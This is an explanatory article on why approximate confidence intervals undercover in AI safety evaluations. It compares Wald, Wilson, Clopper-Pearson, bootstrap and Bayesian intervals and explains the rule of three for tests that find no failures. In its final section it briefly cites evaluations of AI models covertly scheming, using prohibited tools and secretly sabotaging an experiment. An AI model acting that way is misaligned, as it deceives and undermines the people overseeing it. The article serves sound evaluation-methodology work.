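# When approximate confidence intervals undercover in AI safety evaluations

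## What a confidence interval promises and how the promise is tested

An AI safety evaluation runs a model on a set of test items and scores the results. The items might be harmful requests that the model should refuse, or tasks in which an agent could cheat. The outcome is usually a single figure, such as the share of requests refused. This figure always depends partly on chance, since other requests, or other responses to the same requests, would have produced a slightly different one. A confidence interval is a range around the figure that is meant to show how much chance could have changed it.

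Many evaluations of language models come without such a range. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) described error bars as "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests. Evaluators who do report uncertainty mostly rely on the central limit theorem, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025). Under this theorem, the average of many independent values approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. With small samples the approximation can be poor, and the resulting intervals are then usually too narrow. An interval labeled "95%" may contain the true value in only 90% of evaluations, or in 60%, a problem statisticians call undercoverage. This matters for safety because an interval that is too narrow leaves out failure rates that the evidence has not ruled out.

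The true value is the quantity the evaluator wants to know, such as the share of all requests of a certain kind that a model would refuse. The estimate is the figure the evaluator computes from the items actually run. The standard error is the standard deviation the estimates would have if the evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times. In practice the evaluator has to estimate it from one evaluation. For the average of $n$ independent scores, the estimate of it is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which for pass/fail scores with an observed pass rate $\hat p$ is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. A model that refuses 90 of 100 requests has an estimated refusal rate of 90% and a standard error of 3 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 84% to 96%.

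The meaning of a 95% confidence interval goes back to Jerzy Neyman's *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), which gave the practitioner three steps: perform the random experiment, calculate the two limits from the observations, and state that the true value lies between them. The limits must be such that this statement is correct with a fixed probability, whatever the true value is. That probability is the nominal coverage, usually 95%. The actual coverage is the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the true value.

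So the 95% describes the procedure. Neyman denied that the true value has a 95% probability of lying between limits already calculated from the data, say 1 and 2, because it is a constant that either lies there or does not. (A Bayesian credible interval does give a probability for the single case, but it requires a prior distribution for the true value.) The long run can include different problems. A laboratory that measures a thousand different properties of its models, each with a valid 95% interval, can expect about 950 of the intervals to contain the true value. But Neyman required the practitioner to be certain of the form of the probability law that generated the data, and much of the trouble with AI evaluations comes from failing to meet that condition.

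### What counts as a repetition

Coverage is the fraction of repeated evaluations whose intervals contain the true value, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as repeating the evaluation. It could mean drawing new questions, collecting new responses to the same questions, or retraining the model. These choices lead to different true values and different standard errors, even with identical data.

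Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The variance of the average score then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

Here $x$ is the model's expected score on a question, which differs between easy and hard questions, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its responses to the same question. Miller works through a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first term is then 1/12 and the second 1/6. With 100 questions and one response to each, the standard error is 5 points, and the 95% interval extends 9.8 points either way. An evaluator who cares only about those 100 questions can drop the first term, which shrinks the interval to 8.0 points either way.

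An interval undercovers when an evaluator estimates the standard error by rerunning the model on the same questions, then presents the result as a statement about questions in general. In Miller's example, such a nominal 95% interval would have coverage of about 89%. If the evaluator averages ten responses per question, the response term falls to 1/60 while the question term stays at 1/12, and coverage drops to about 58%. The additional runs improve the estimate but lower the interval's coverage, because they reduce the only source of variation the interval takes into account.

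Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that researchers sometimes use the spread between runs as their only measure of noise. In Wang's counterexample, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions deterministically, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. Repeating the test would reproduce both scores, so the spread between runs is zero. But across fresh sets of 100 questions, each score would have a standard deviation of 5 questions, so the difference of 2 is no evidence that the second model is better.

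Sometimes the fixed set is the right target. Wang mentions a driving test whose questions are public and a list of specific open problems that someone wants solved. This is seldom the case in safety evaluations, because people who misuse a model can write requests that appear in no benchmark.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls the two targets benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, meaning performance across the wider population of similar questions. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, compares intervals for both on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The textbook calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the results by $\sqrt{n}$, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily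 wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

New training runs are another kind of repetition, and neither term in Miller's formula includes them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an experiment that fine-tuned five copies of each model, changing only the random seed, and measured their harmfulness with SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Some of that gap came from randomness in the responses, because the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 0.7.

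*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) makes a similar comparison under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token, so the responses add no randomness. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, the usual sampling error was ±3.4 points, and the variation from retraining was roughly twice as large. An interval should include this variation when a researcher claims that a training method makes models safer, because the next person to use the method will get a different model. A company that will deploy one finished model can leave it out.

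### Four ways to build the interval

Take $n$ independent pass/fail items with $x$ passes, so that $\hat p = x/n$, and let $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. The Wald interval is the normal approximation in its plainest form:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The Wald interval is the one found in most textbooks. Its weakness is that its standard error is calculated from the estimate $\hat p$. When $\hat p$ happens to be close to 1, the standard error is also small, so the best results look the most precise, and at $\hat p = 1$ the interval has zero width.

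Wilson's interval also uses the normal approximation, but with the standard error that would hold if a candidate value $p$ were the truth. It keeps every $p$ whose distance from $\hat p$ is at most $z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Solving this condition for $p$ means solving a quadratic equation, and the result is

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \pm \frac{z\sqrt{n}}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4n}}$$

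*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) explains the midpoint that replaces $\hat p$ as an average that includes about four extra observations, half of them passes and half failures. These pull the interval towards 50%, strongly in a small sample and hardly at all in a large one. They also keep the width positive when every item passes.

The Clopper-Pearson interval does without the normal approximation and works from the exact binomial probabilities. For a number of passes $X$ out of $n$, its lower limit is the value of $p$ at which a result as high as the observed one, or higher, would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit does the same for low results:

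$$P(X \ge x \mid p_{\text{lower}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_{\text{upper}}) = 0.025$$

If no item passes, the lower limit is 0, and if all pass, the upper limit is 1. Statistical software finds the limits as quantiles of beta distributions. For independent trials with a common pass probability, coverage is at least 95% for every true value and every $n$. The price is width, and Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, considered the interval "wastefully conservative" for anyone who does not need a strict guarantee. (Bounds that hold at any sample size also exist for scores other than pass and fail.)

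The percentile bootstrap replaces formulas with computation:

1. Draw $n$ items at random from the $n$ observed items, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the score on this resample.
3. Repeat both steps many times, say 1,000.
4. Sort the 1,000 scores and take the 25th and the 975th as the limits.

The bootstrap works for almost any score. The F1 score, for example, combines two error rates of a classifier and is not a simple proportion, so neither the Wilson nor the Clopper-Pearson formula applies to it, but the bootstrap can be used unchanged. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages. It also does not make up for a small sample. Taking more resamples reduces the randomness of the resampling, but they all come from the same observed items, so if none of those items is a failure, no resample will contain one.

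### Measuring coverage

An evaluator cannot check whether a single published interval contains the true value, because nobody knows that value. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true pass rate, say 95%, and a sample size. A computer generates a dataset from that pass rate, calculates the interval exactly as an evaluator would, and records whether the interval contains the true rate. It repeats this for thousands of datasets, and the measured coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true rate.

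Measured coverage is also subject to sampling error. With 1,000 simulated datasets and coverage near 95%, its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so a sound method could plausibly produce a result of 94% but not 85%. Bowyer and colleagues generated 200 datasets for each of 100 true pass rates at sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100, or 80,000 datasets in all. They then repeated the simulation five times, which reduced the standard errors to about a tenth of a point.

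The choice of true values matters more than the number of datasets. Anglin fixed the pass rate at six values between 0.5 and 0.95 and measured coverage separately at each. Bowyer and colleagues, in their basic experiment, drew pass rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and reported the average coverage. That average can look acceptable even when coverage is poor in one part of the range, whereas Neyman's definition requires the stated coverage at every true value. Coverage can also change abruptly. Brown and colleagues calculated that with 100 trials, the nominal 95% Wald interval has a coverage of 95.2% if the true proportion is 0.106 and 91.1% if it is 0.107. This happens because the number of passes must be a whole number, so only a limited set of intervals is possible, and a tiny change in the true proportion can move it outside one of them. Safety evaluations usually involve pass rates near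 100%, which get little weight in an average over all pass rates.

The coverage measured in a simulation also depends on the assumptions used to generate the data. If the simulated items are independent but the real ones are not, the real coverage can be much lower than the simulated coverage.

For a small pass/fail test no simulation is needed, since one can list every possible result. Suppose a model behaves safely 95% of the time and an evaluator tests it on 20 independent prompts. The probability that all 20 pass is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. In that event $\hat p = 1$, the Wald standard error is $\sqrt{1 \times 0/20} = 0$, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. It misses the true value of 95%. With 19 passes the standard error is $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/20} = 0.049$, and the interval, from 0.854 to 1.046, contains the truth, though it also extends to impossible values above 1. The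 remaining cases work the same way:

| Prompts passed | Probability | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.358 | 1.000–1.000, misses | 0.839–1.000 | 0.832–1.000 |
| 19 | 0.377 | 0.854–1.046 | 0.764–0.991 | 0.751–0.999 |
| 18 | 0.189 | 0.769–1.031 | 0.699–0.972 | 0.683–0.988 |
| 17 | 0.060 | 0.694–1.006 | 0.640–0.948, misses | 0.621–0.968 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.625–0.975 | 0.584–0.919, misses | 0.563–0.943, misses |
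| 15 or fewer | 0.003 | misses | misses | misses |
| **Coverage** | | **64%** | **92%** | **98%** |

The bottom row shows each method's coverage, which is the total probability of the results whose interval contains 0.95. The nominally 95% Wald interval has a coverage of about 64%, and almost all of the shortfall comes from the perfect score. The percentile bootstrap also fails on a perfect score, because every resample of 20 passes consists of 20 passes, so its coverage cannot exceed 64% either. Wilson's coverage is slightly below 95% at this particular true value because its interval for 17 passes narrowly excludes 0.95. Clopper-Pearson's coverage is above 95%, which its guarantee allows.

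The Wald interval performs worse for a safer model. If the model behaved safely 99.9% of the time, it would pass all 20 prompts with probability 0.98, and the interval would contain the true value in only about 2% of evaluations. Brown and colleagues state the general result that, for any fixed number of trials, the coverage of the Wald interval falls to zero as the true proportion approaches 0 or 1.

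### When some observations count for more than others

In the 20-prompt test, every observation has the same weight. Some evaluations draw samples from one distribution, the proposal, to learn about another, the target. The evaluator corrects for the difference by multiplying each observation by an importance weight, the sample's probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal.

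Suppose a deployed model complies with a certain harmful request 1% of the time and refuses otherwise. A new model would comply 20% of the time, and an evaluator wants to estimate that rate from the old model's responses alone, knowing the probability that each model assigns to each response. A compliant response gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20, and a refusal gets 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the compliant responses divided by the number of all responses. It is correct on average, because an average of 1% of the responses are compliant and each counts 20 times, which gives 20%.

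The estimate from a single evaluation may be far off. The probability that 100 responses from the old model include no compliant one is $0.99^{100}$, about 0.37. In that case the estimate is 0%, with a standard error of zero, for a model that complies one time in five. One compliant response gives an estimate of 20% and two give 40%, so the estimate depends on one or two of the 100 responses.

Weights cause problems when they are large and fall on rare outcomes, but they can also make an estimate more precise. If the evaluator samples from the model that complies 20% of the time to estimate the other model's 1% compliance rate, each compliant response has a weight of only 0.05. About 20 of 100 responses are compliant, and the standard error is 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1 point when sampling the 1% model directly.

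Undercoverage in AI evaluations has three main causes. The first is too few items, which makes the normal approximation poor. A small sample may also contain no failures, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The second is dependence between items, for example when several questions concern the same passage of text. The sample then holds less information than its size suggests, and the standard formula understates the variance by a factor called the design effect. The third is an average dominated by rare large values. Most samples contain too few of these values, so the estimate and its standard error both tend to be too small.

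## Small benchmarks of independent questions

Researchers disagree about which interval to report even for the simplest kind of evaluation, in which the questions are independent and each is scored as pass or fail. Miller recommends the normal approximation, with a standard error from the central limit theorem. Bowyer and colleagues advise against it for benchmarks of fewer than a few hundred questions and prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian credible interval.

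Miller's case rests on how much a single formula can do. The theorem applies to any scores with finite variance, so the same calculation works for pass/fail results, partial credit and differences between two models, and it extends to questions that share a source. A reader who has only two published scores and their standard errors can still compare the models, because the standard error of the difference between independent results is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$. The approximation also tells an evaluator how many questions to write. To detect a true difference of $\delta$ between two models that answer the same questions, the benchmark needs about

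$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2}$$

questions. Here $\omega^2$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' expected scores. (Randomness in the responses adds to it.) A false-positive rate of 5% gives $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference gives $z_\beta = 0.84$. With $\omega^2 = 1/9$ and a difference of 3 percentage points, the formula gives 969, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

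Miller requires "a large number of questions" but doesn't say how many. One of the paper's examples is HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems.

Bowyer and colleagues point out that many benchmarks will never have 1,000 questions. Expert labels are expensive. CUAD, a collection of 510 annotated legal contracts, cost an estimated $2 million. MLE-bench consists of 75 machine-learning competitions, and one round of the AIME mathematics contest has 15 problems. Large benchmarks often consist of small subtasks that are too different to pool. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for thousands of questions, but they argue that the alternatives are as easy to compute and do no worse on large benchmarks, so an evaluator who uses them never has to decide whether a sample is large enough. For the same reason, they do not name an exact cutoff.

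The dispute concerns benchmarks of perhaps ten to a few hundred questions, where its importance depends on the score. Suppose a model solves 137 of HumanEval's 164 problems. The Wald interval runs from 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval from 77.1% to 88.4%, a difference that would rarely change a decision. If the model solves 163, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1.8% with the Wald interval and 3.4% with the Wilson interval.

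### Coverage for a single model

The main evidence comes from the simulations described earlier, with true accuracies drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and four dataset sizes from 3 to 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues computed each type of interval at nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%. The normal approximation and the bootstrap fell well short of nominal coverage on small datasets. Even at 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Coverage stayed close to nominal at every size for the Wilson and credible intervals, and stayed above nominal for Clopper-Pearson.

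At 100 questions, about three quarters of the gap between 95% and 92.5% coverage comes from two scores, 0 and 100. When the true accuracy is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each of the 101 possible scores is equally likely too. The model therefore gets everything right or everything wrong in 2 out of 101 datasets on average, and in those datasets the Wald interval has zero width and misses the true accuracy. If the interval had exactly 95% coverage for the other 99 scores, total coverage would be 93.1%, which accounts for 1.9 of the 2.5 missing percentage points. The normal approximation causes little problem for an evaluator whose model scores 60 out of 100.

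On smaller benchmarks such scores are common. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for several models on a tool-use test by the software company LangChain. Its 20 questions ask the model to spell out strings using 26 tools, each of which types one letter of the alphabet. Some of the Wald intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others collapsed to a single point. According to the paper, a Wald interval extends outside the possible range when the share of right or wrong answers is above zero but below $1/(1 + n/z^2)$. For 20 questions this threshold is 16%, so the interval passes 100% when a model makes one, two or three mistakes, and falls below 0% when it gets one, two or three answers right. It collapses to a point when the answers are all right or all wrong, so 8 of the 21 possible scores produce one of these problems. The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and credible intervals had neither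 problem.

### The Beta-Bernoulli interval

The credible interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts from a prior distribution for the true accuracy $\theta$. They choose the uniform prior, which treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the test. Each question is a Bernoulli trial, meaning that the model passes it with probability $\theta$. After $x$ passes on $n$ questions, Bayes' rule gives a beta distribution:

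$$\theta \mid x \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1 + x,\; 1 + n - x)$$

The 95% interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of this distribution to the 97.5% quantile. The two 1s in the formula come from the prior, which has the same effect as adding one pass and one failure to the results.

Suppose a model answers 9 of 10 questions correctly. The posterior is Beta(10, 2), and the probability that $\theta$ lies below some value $t$ is $11t^{10} - 10t^{11}$. Setting this expression equal to 0.025 gives $t = 0.587$, and setting it equal to 0.975 gives $t = 0.977$. The four intervals for this result are:

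| Method | 95% interval for 9 of 10 |
|---|---|
| Wald | 71.4% to 108.6% |
| Wilson | 59.6% to 98.2% |
| Beta-Bernoulli | 58.7% to 97.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 55.5% to 99.7% |

The Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals are nearly the same because both pull the estimate towards 50%. The Wald interval excludes an accuracy of 65%, even though a model with that accuracy would get at least 9 of 10 questions right about once in twelve attempts.

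### Average coverage and coverage at one accuracy

The simulations favored the Bayesian interval because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the uniform distribution, which is also the interval's prior. Among simulated datasets with 9 passes out of 10, the true accuracies therefore follow the Beta(10, 2) distribution, and 95% of them lie within the Bayesian interval of 58.7% to 97.7%. The Bayesian interval also contains 95% of the true accuracies for every other score and number of questions. Its average coverage had to be 95%, so this result confirms that the code works but is not evidence for the method. The Wilson interval also did well, although it does not use this prior.

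Bowyer and colleagues address part of this objection in the paper's appendix. They kept the uniform prior for the interval but drew the true accuracies from three other distributions, centered on 50%, 83% and 17%. With small samples, the credible intervals were too wide and their coverage was above nominal, because the true accuracies clustered in a narrow range that the uniform prior did not reflect. The excess coverage disappeared fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. Across these experiments, the Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal approximation.

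But none of the three distributions represents the nearly perfect models common in safety evaluations. The one centered on 83%, Beta(100, 20), has a standard deviation of about 3 points and rarely produces an accuracy above 90%. The appendix also reports similar results for fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 datasets each, but includes no accuracy above 95%.

Neyman's definition makes fixed accuracies the proper test of a confidence interval. The table gives the exact coverage for 10 questions, calculated in the same way as for the 20-prompt test:

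| True accuracy | Wald | Wilson | Beta-Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 98% | 98% |
| 80% | 89% | 97% | 97% |
| 95% | 40% | 91% | 91% |
| 98% | 18% | 98% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Average over all accuracies | 77% | 95% | 95% |

The last row is the kind of figure reported for the main simulations, and it does not show how sharply coverage falls in the rows above it. At a true accuracy of 98%, the Beta-Bernoulli interval for 9 passes ends at 97.7%, just below the true value, so the interval contains the true value only when the model passes all ten questions, which has a probability of 82%. At a true accuracy of 99.9%, even the interval for a perfect score ends too low, at 99.8%.

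Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found the same weakness in simulations that fixed the pass rate at twelve values between 2% and 98%. The Bayesian interval's coverage averaged 94.9% but fell as low as 81.0%. The Wilson interval averaged 95.3% with a low of 90.8%, and Clopper-Pearson never fell below 95.0%. The Wald interval averaged 82.6% with a low of 16.6%, and the percentile bootstrap did no better.

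Brown and colleagues had already addressed the problem at the extremes in 2001. They recommended a Bayesian interval with a different prior, the Jeffreys prior Beta(½, ½), which adds half a pass and half a failure. But they set the upper limit to 1 when every trial succeeds and the lower limit to 0 when every trial fails. Without this change, they noted, coverage would fall to zero as the true proportion approached 0 or 1. Bowyer and colleagues' code for the Beta-Bernoulli interval does not include this change, so an evaluator of a very safe model should add it or use the Wilson interval.

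The Wilson interval can also undercover. Brown and colleagues showed that its large-sample coverage drops to 83.8% when the true failure rate is about $0.18/n$, or 0.18% for 100 questions. At that rate, even a single failure puts the whole interval just above the true rate, so only evaluations with no failures give intervals that contain it. The drop occurs over a narrow range of failure rates and is much smaller than the Wald interval's.

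The same paper shows why a threshold of "a few hundred" questions offers limited protection. Suppose a model fails 0.5% of the time. The coverage of the Wald interval rises slowly with the number of questions, reaching 94.5% at 591, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the interval from an evaluation with exactly one failure, which happens about 15% of the time, no longer contains the true failure rate. The upper limit of that interval is 0.5006% with 591 questions and 0.4997% with 592. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 questions and then drops to 85.2% at 954.

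Coverage depends mainly on the expected number of failures (or successes, if those are rarer), and even 592 questions at this failure rate produce only about three failures. Many textbooks accept the Wald interval once the expected numbers of failures and successes both reach 5 or 10. Even then, according to Brown and colleagues, coverage in large samples can fall to 87.5% under the first rule and 92.6% under the second.

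This dependence on the failure rate also explains why the studies report different figures for the same method. At 100 questions, the Wald interval's coverage was 92.5% when Bowyer and colleagues drew accuracies uniformly, and 91.3% when Arawjo used twelve pass rates, seven of which were at most 10% or at least 90%. Arawjo also drew small samples of questions from large benchmarks that real models had answered, and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true value. In these tests, the Wald interval's coverage was 94.9% at 100 questions but 84.9% at 15, while the Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to 96% throughout. Miller's recommendation does little harm at the upper end of this range if the models make a fair number of mistakes.

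An interval can have better coverage without being wider. *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002) compared the expected lengths of several intervals. The Agresti-Coull interval, a simplified Wilson interval that adds two passes and two failures and then applies the Wald formula, was always the longest. The other alternatives were shorter than the Wald interval except when the true proportion was near 0 or 1, where the Wald interval is too short to be useful.

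### Comparing two models

Evaluators comparing two models treat the samples as independent if the models answered different questions or if only their overall scores are public. Bowyer and colleagues simulated this case by drawing each model's accuracy separately from the uniform distribution. The normal approximation for the difference again had coverage far below nominal for small samples. For example, if each model answers ten questions and gets them all right, the estimated difference and its standard error are both zero. The interval then contains only zero, even though ten questions are too few to show that the models are equally accurate.

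Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution, a standard correction for small samples, improved coverage. But the intervals for very small samples became more than 100 points wide and therefore useless. The Bayesian method draws, say, 2,000 values from each model's beta distribution, subtracts them in pairs and takes the middle 95% of the differences. Its coverage was close to nominal at all four sizes, although the matching prior helped here too.

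The same draws give an interval for the odds ratio, which is one model's odds of success, $\theta_A/(1-\theta_A)$, divided by the other's. The usual alternative is to invert Fisher's exact test, which guarantees coverage but can produce infinitely wide intervals. This happened for 17% of intervals with 10 questions per model and 1.9% with 100.

When both models answer the same questions, Miller advises evaluators to analyze the difference in scores on each question. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, and taking the difference cancels this shared difficulty. In Miller's example, where two models' scores are uniform between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third without adding questions. The advice applies whichever type of interval evaluators use, and Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a paired method.

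To simulate paired results, they draw two correlated, normally distributed values for each question, one per model, and a model passes the question if its value is positive. The correlation varies between datasets and averages one third. To compute the Bayesian interval, they draw 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior, weight each combination by the probability of the observed results under it, and read the interval from the weighted draws. All the non-Bayesian methods in the comparison fell well short of nominal coverage on small samples.

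With mismatched priors, the paired Bayesian interval still approached nominal coverage at least as quickly as the paired normal approximation. When the models' accuracies were fixed, the two methods had very similar coverage if the models were equally accurate, but the Bayesian method was more reliable if their accuracies differed by 3 or 8 points.

Arawjo tested the paired methods under harsher conditions, including cases where nearly all the disagreements between the models favor one of them. The Bonett-Price interval, an adjusted Wald interval that adds one imaginary question that only the first model passes and one that only the second passes, had the best worst-case coverage among the methods tested. Its coverage never fell below 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the paired Bayesian method, and it ran about 80 times as fast. However, it detected real differences less often, in 20% of the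 simulated comparisons compared with 24% for the Bayesian method.

Arawjo reports that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. This is likely because the method relies on importance weights, and as the number of questions grows, fewer of the 10,000 prior draws fit the data, until a handful determine the interval.

The paired bootstrap did much worse than either method. Its coverage averaged 78.1% and was only 88.6% even with 100 questions. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for any evaluation with fewer than 100 questions. The Python library presented in *evalci* (2026) still returns a bootstrap interval for the difference between two models on the same questions, although it computes Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals for a single model's accuracy.

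### The F1 score

Accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier that looks for something rare. If 10 of 100 messages are harmful, a filter that flags nothing is 90% accurate. Researchers therefore report precision, the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful messages that the filter flags. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

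$TP$ is the number of harmful messages flagged (true positives), $FP$ is the number of harmless messages flagged (false positives), and $FN$ is the number of harmful messages missed (false negatives). A filter that flags 8 of the 10 harmful messages and 2 harmless ones has precision, recall and F1 score all equal to 0.8.

The F1 score is not a simple proportion, so its standard error is approximated with the delta method, which replaces the ratio of counts with a straight line near the estimate. Bowyer and colleagues compared this method and the bootstrap with a Bayesian interval that extends the Beta-Bernoulli model from two outcomes to four. The Bayesian method adds one to each of the four counts (the fourth is harmless messages left alone), draws the four underlying probabilities from the resulting Dirichlet distribution, and computes F1 from each draw. The Bayesian interval's coverage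 stayed close to the nominal level, while the bootstrap's was consistently below it.

The simulation also drew the true probabilities from the prior, under which half of all messages are harmful on average. Anglin tested a case closer to practice, in which only 10% of the texts belonged to the category of interest and the true precision and recall were fixed at values from 0.5 to 0.95. With 30 to 100 texts, the percentile bootstrap for the F1 score rarely reached 90% coverage, and with 100 to 300 its coverage was often still below 95%. Recall is estimated only from the positive cases, and a sample of 100 texts contains only about 10 of them.

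Anglin's remedy adds one observation to each of the four counts before resampling, the same four that the Bayesian method adds through its prior. This brought coverage to about 95% or above in almost every condition. In the smallest samples, the added observations have a large effect on the estimates. A set of 30 texts has about three positive cases, and the remedy adds two more, one caught and one missed.

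## Safety tests that observe no harmful output

When a safety test finds no failures, as in the 20-prompt test, the Wald and bootstrap intervals for the failure rate both run from 0% to 0%, so they miss the true rate of any model that can fail. The problem remains with a few hundred prompts. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts. A test with 520 prompts, the size of the harmful-request benchmark AdvBench, will find no harmful answers 59% of the time, so neither interval's coverage can exceed 41%.

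### The rule of three

A clean test does rule out high failure rates. If $n$ independent trials each fail with probability $p$, the probability that none fails is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability equals 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of evaluations would find no failures. An evaluator who states the bound after every test that finds no failures will therefore be wrong in fewer than 5% of evaluations, whatever the true rate is. That 5% is a share of all evaluations, including those that find failures. If every model a laboratory tested had a failure rate of 1%, a test of 520 prompts would rarely find no failures, but the bound would be wrong every time that happened.

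Because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$, $0.05^{1/n}$ is close to $1 - 3/n$ and the bound is close to $3/n$. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9%, or 1 in 7 | 15.0% |
| 84 | 3.50%, or 1 in 29 | 3.57% |
| 520 | 0.574%, or 1 in 174 | 0.577% |
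| 2,800 | 0.107%, or 1 in 935 | 0.107% |

The last row could be an evaluation for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own. Even if 2,800 rollouts (complete attempts at a task) show no misbehavior, the true rate could be 1 in 935. At that rate, the model would misbehave about 1,070 times in a million tasks.

The 84 trials come from *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026), where agents never used a prohibited tool. The paper reports the one-sided upper limit of 3.50%. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows only a 2.5% error probability on each side, so its upper limit after a test with no failures is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, or about $3.7/n$, which is 4.30% for 84 runs. An evaluator who planned a two-sided interval should keep its limit, because switching to the one-sided limit only when no failures appear can reduce coverage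 to about 94%.

With 20 trials the bound is very loose. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in a simulated AI company where each, as a research agent, could secretly sabotage an experiment. Ten of the models never did so in 20 runs each, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on each model's sabotage rate. A model with a rate of 3% would complete 20 runs without sabotage more than half the time. Pooling the 200 runs lowers the bound to 1.5%, but only for the average rate of the ten models. One model could still have a rate near 14% if the other nine had rates of zero.

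### What a clean test can support

Kaur asks how far a clean result should change someone's beliefs about a model. The calculation compares two hypotheses, a failure rate of $p$ and a failure rate of half that, by the probability that each gives to a clean result:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the odds of the higher rate before the test by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after it. For 520 prompts and a rate of 0.1%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77, so someone who began at even odds would still give the higher rate a probability of 44%. For a rate of 1%, the probability would fall to 7%. Kaur turns the formula around to find how many clean prompts each claim requires:

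| Claim | $p$ = 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the higher rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to support every claim at a rate of 1% but only the claim of halved odds at 0.1%. For rarer harms, Kaur would let a laboratory state only the upper bound. How strong the evidence must be for a regulator depends on how bad each mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the odds to fall to a hundredth.

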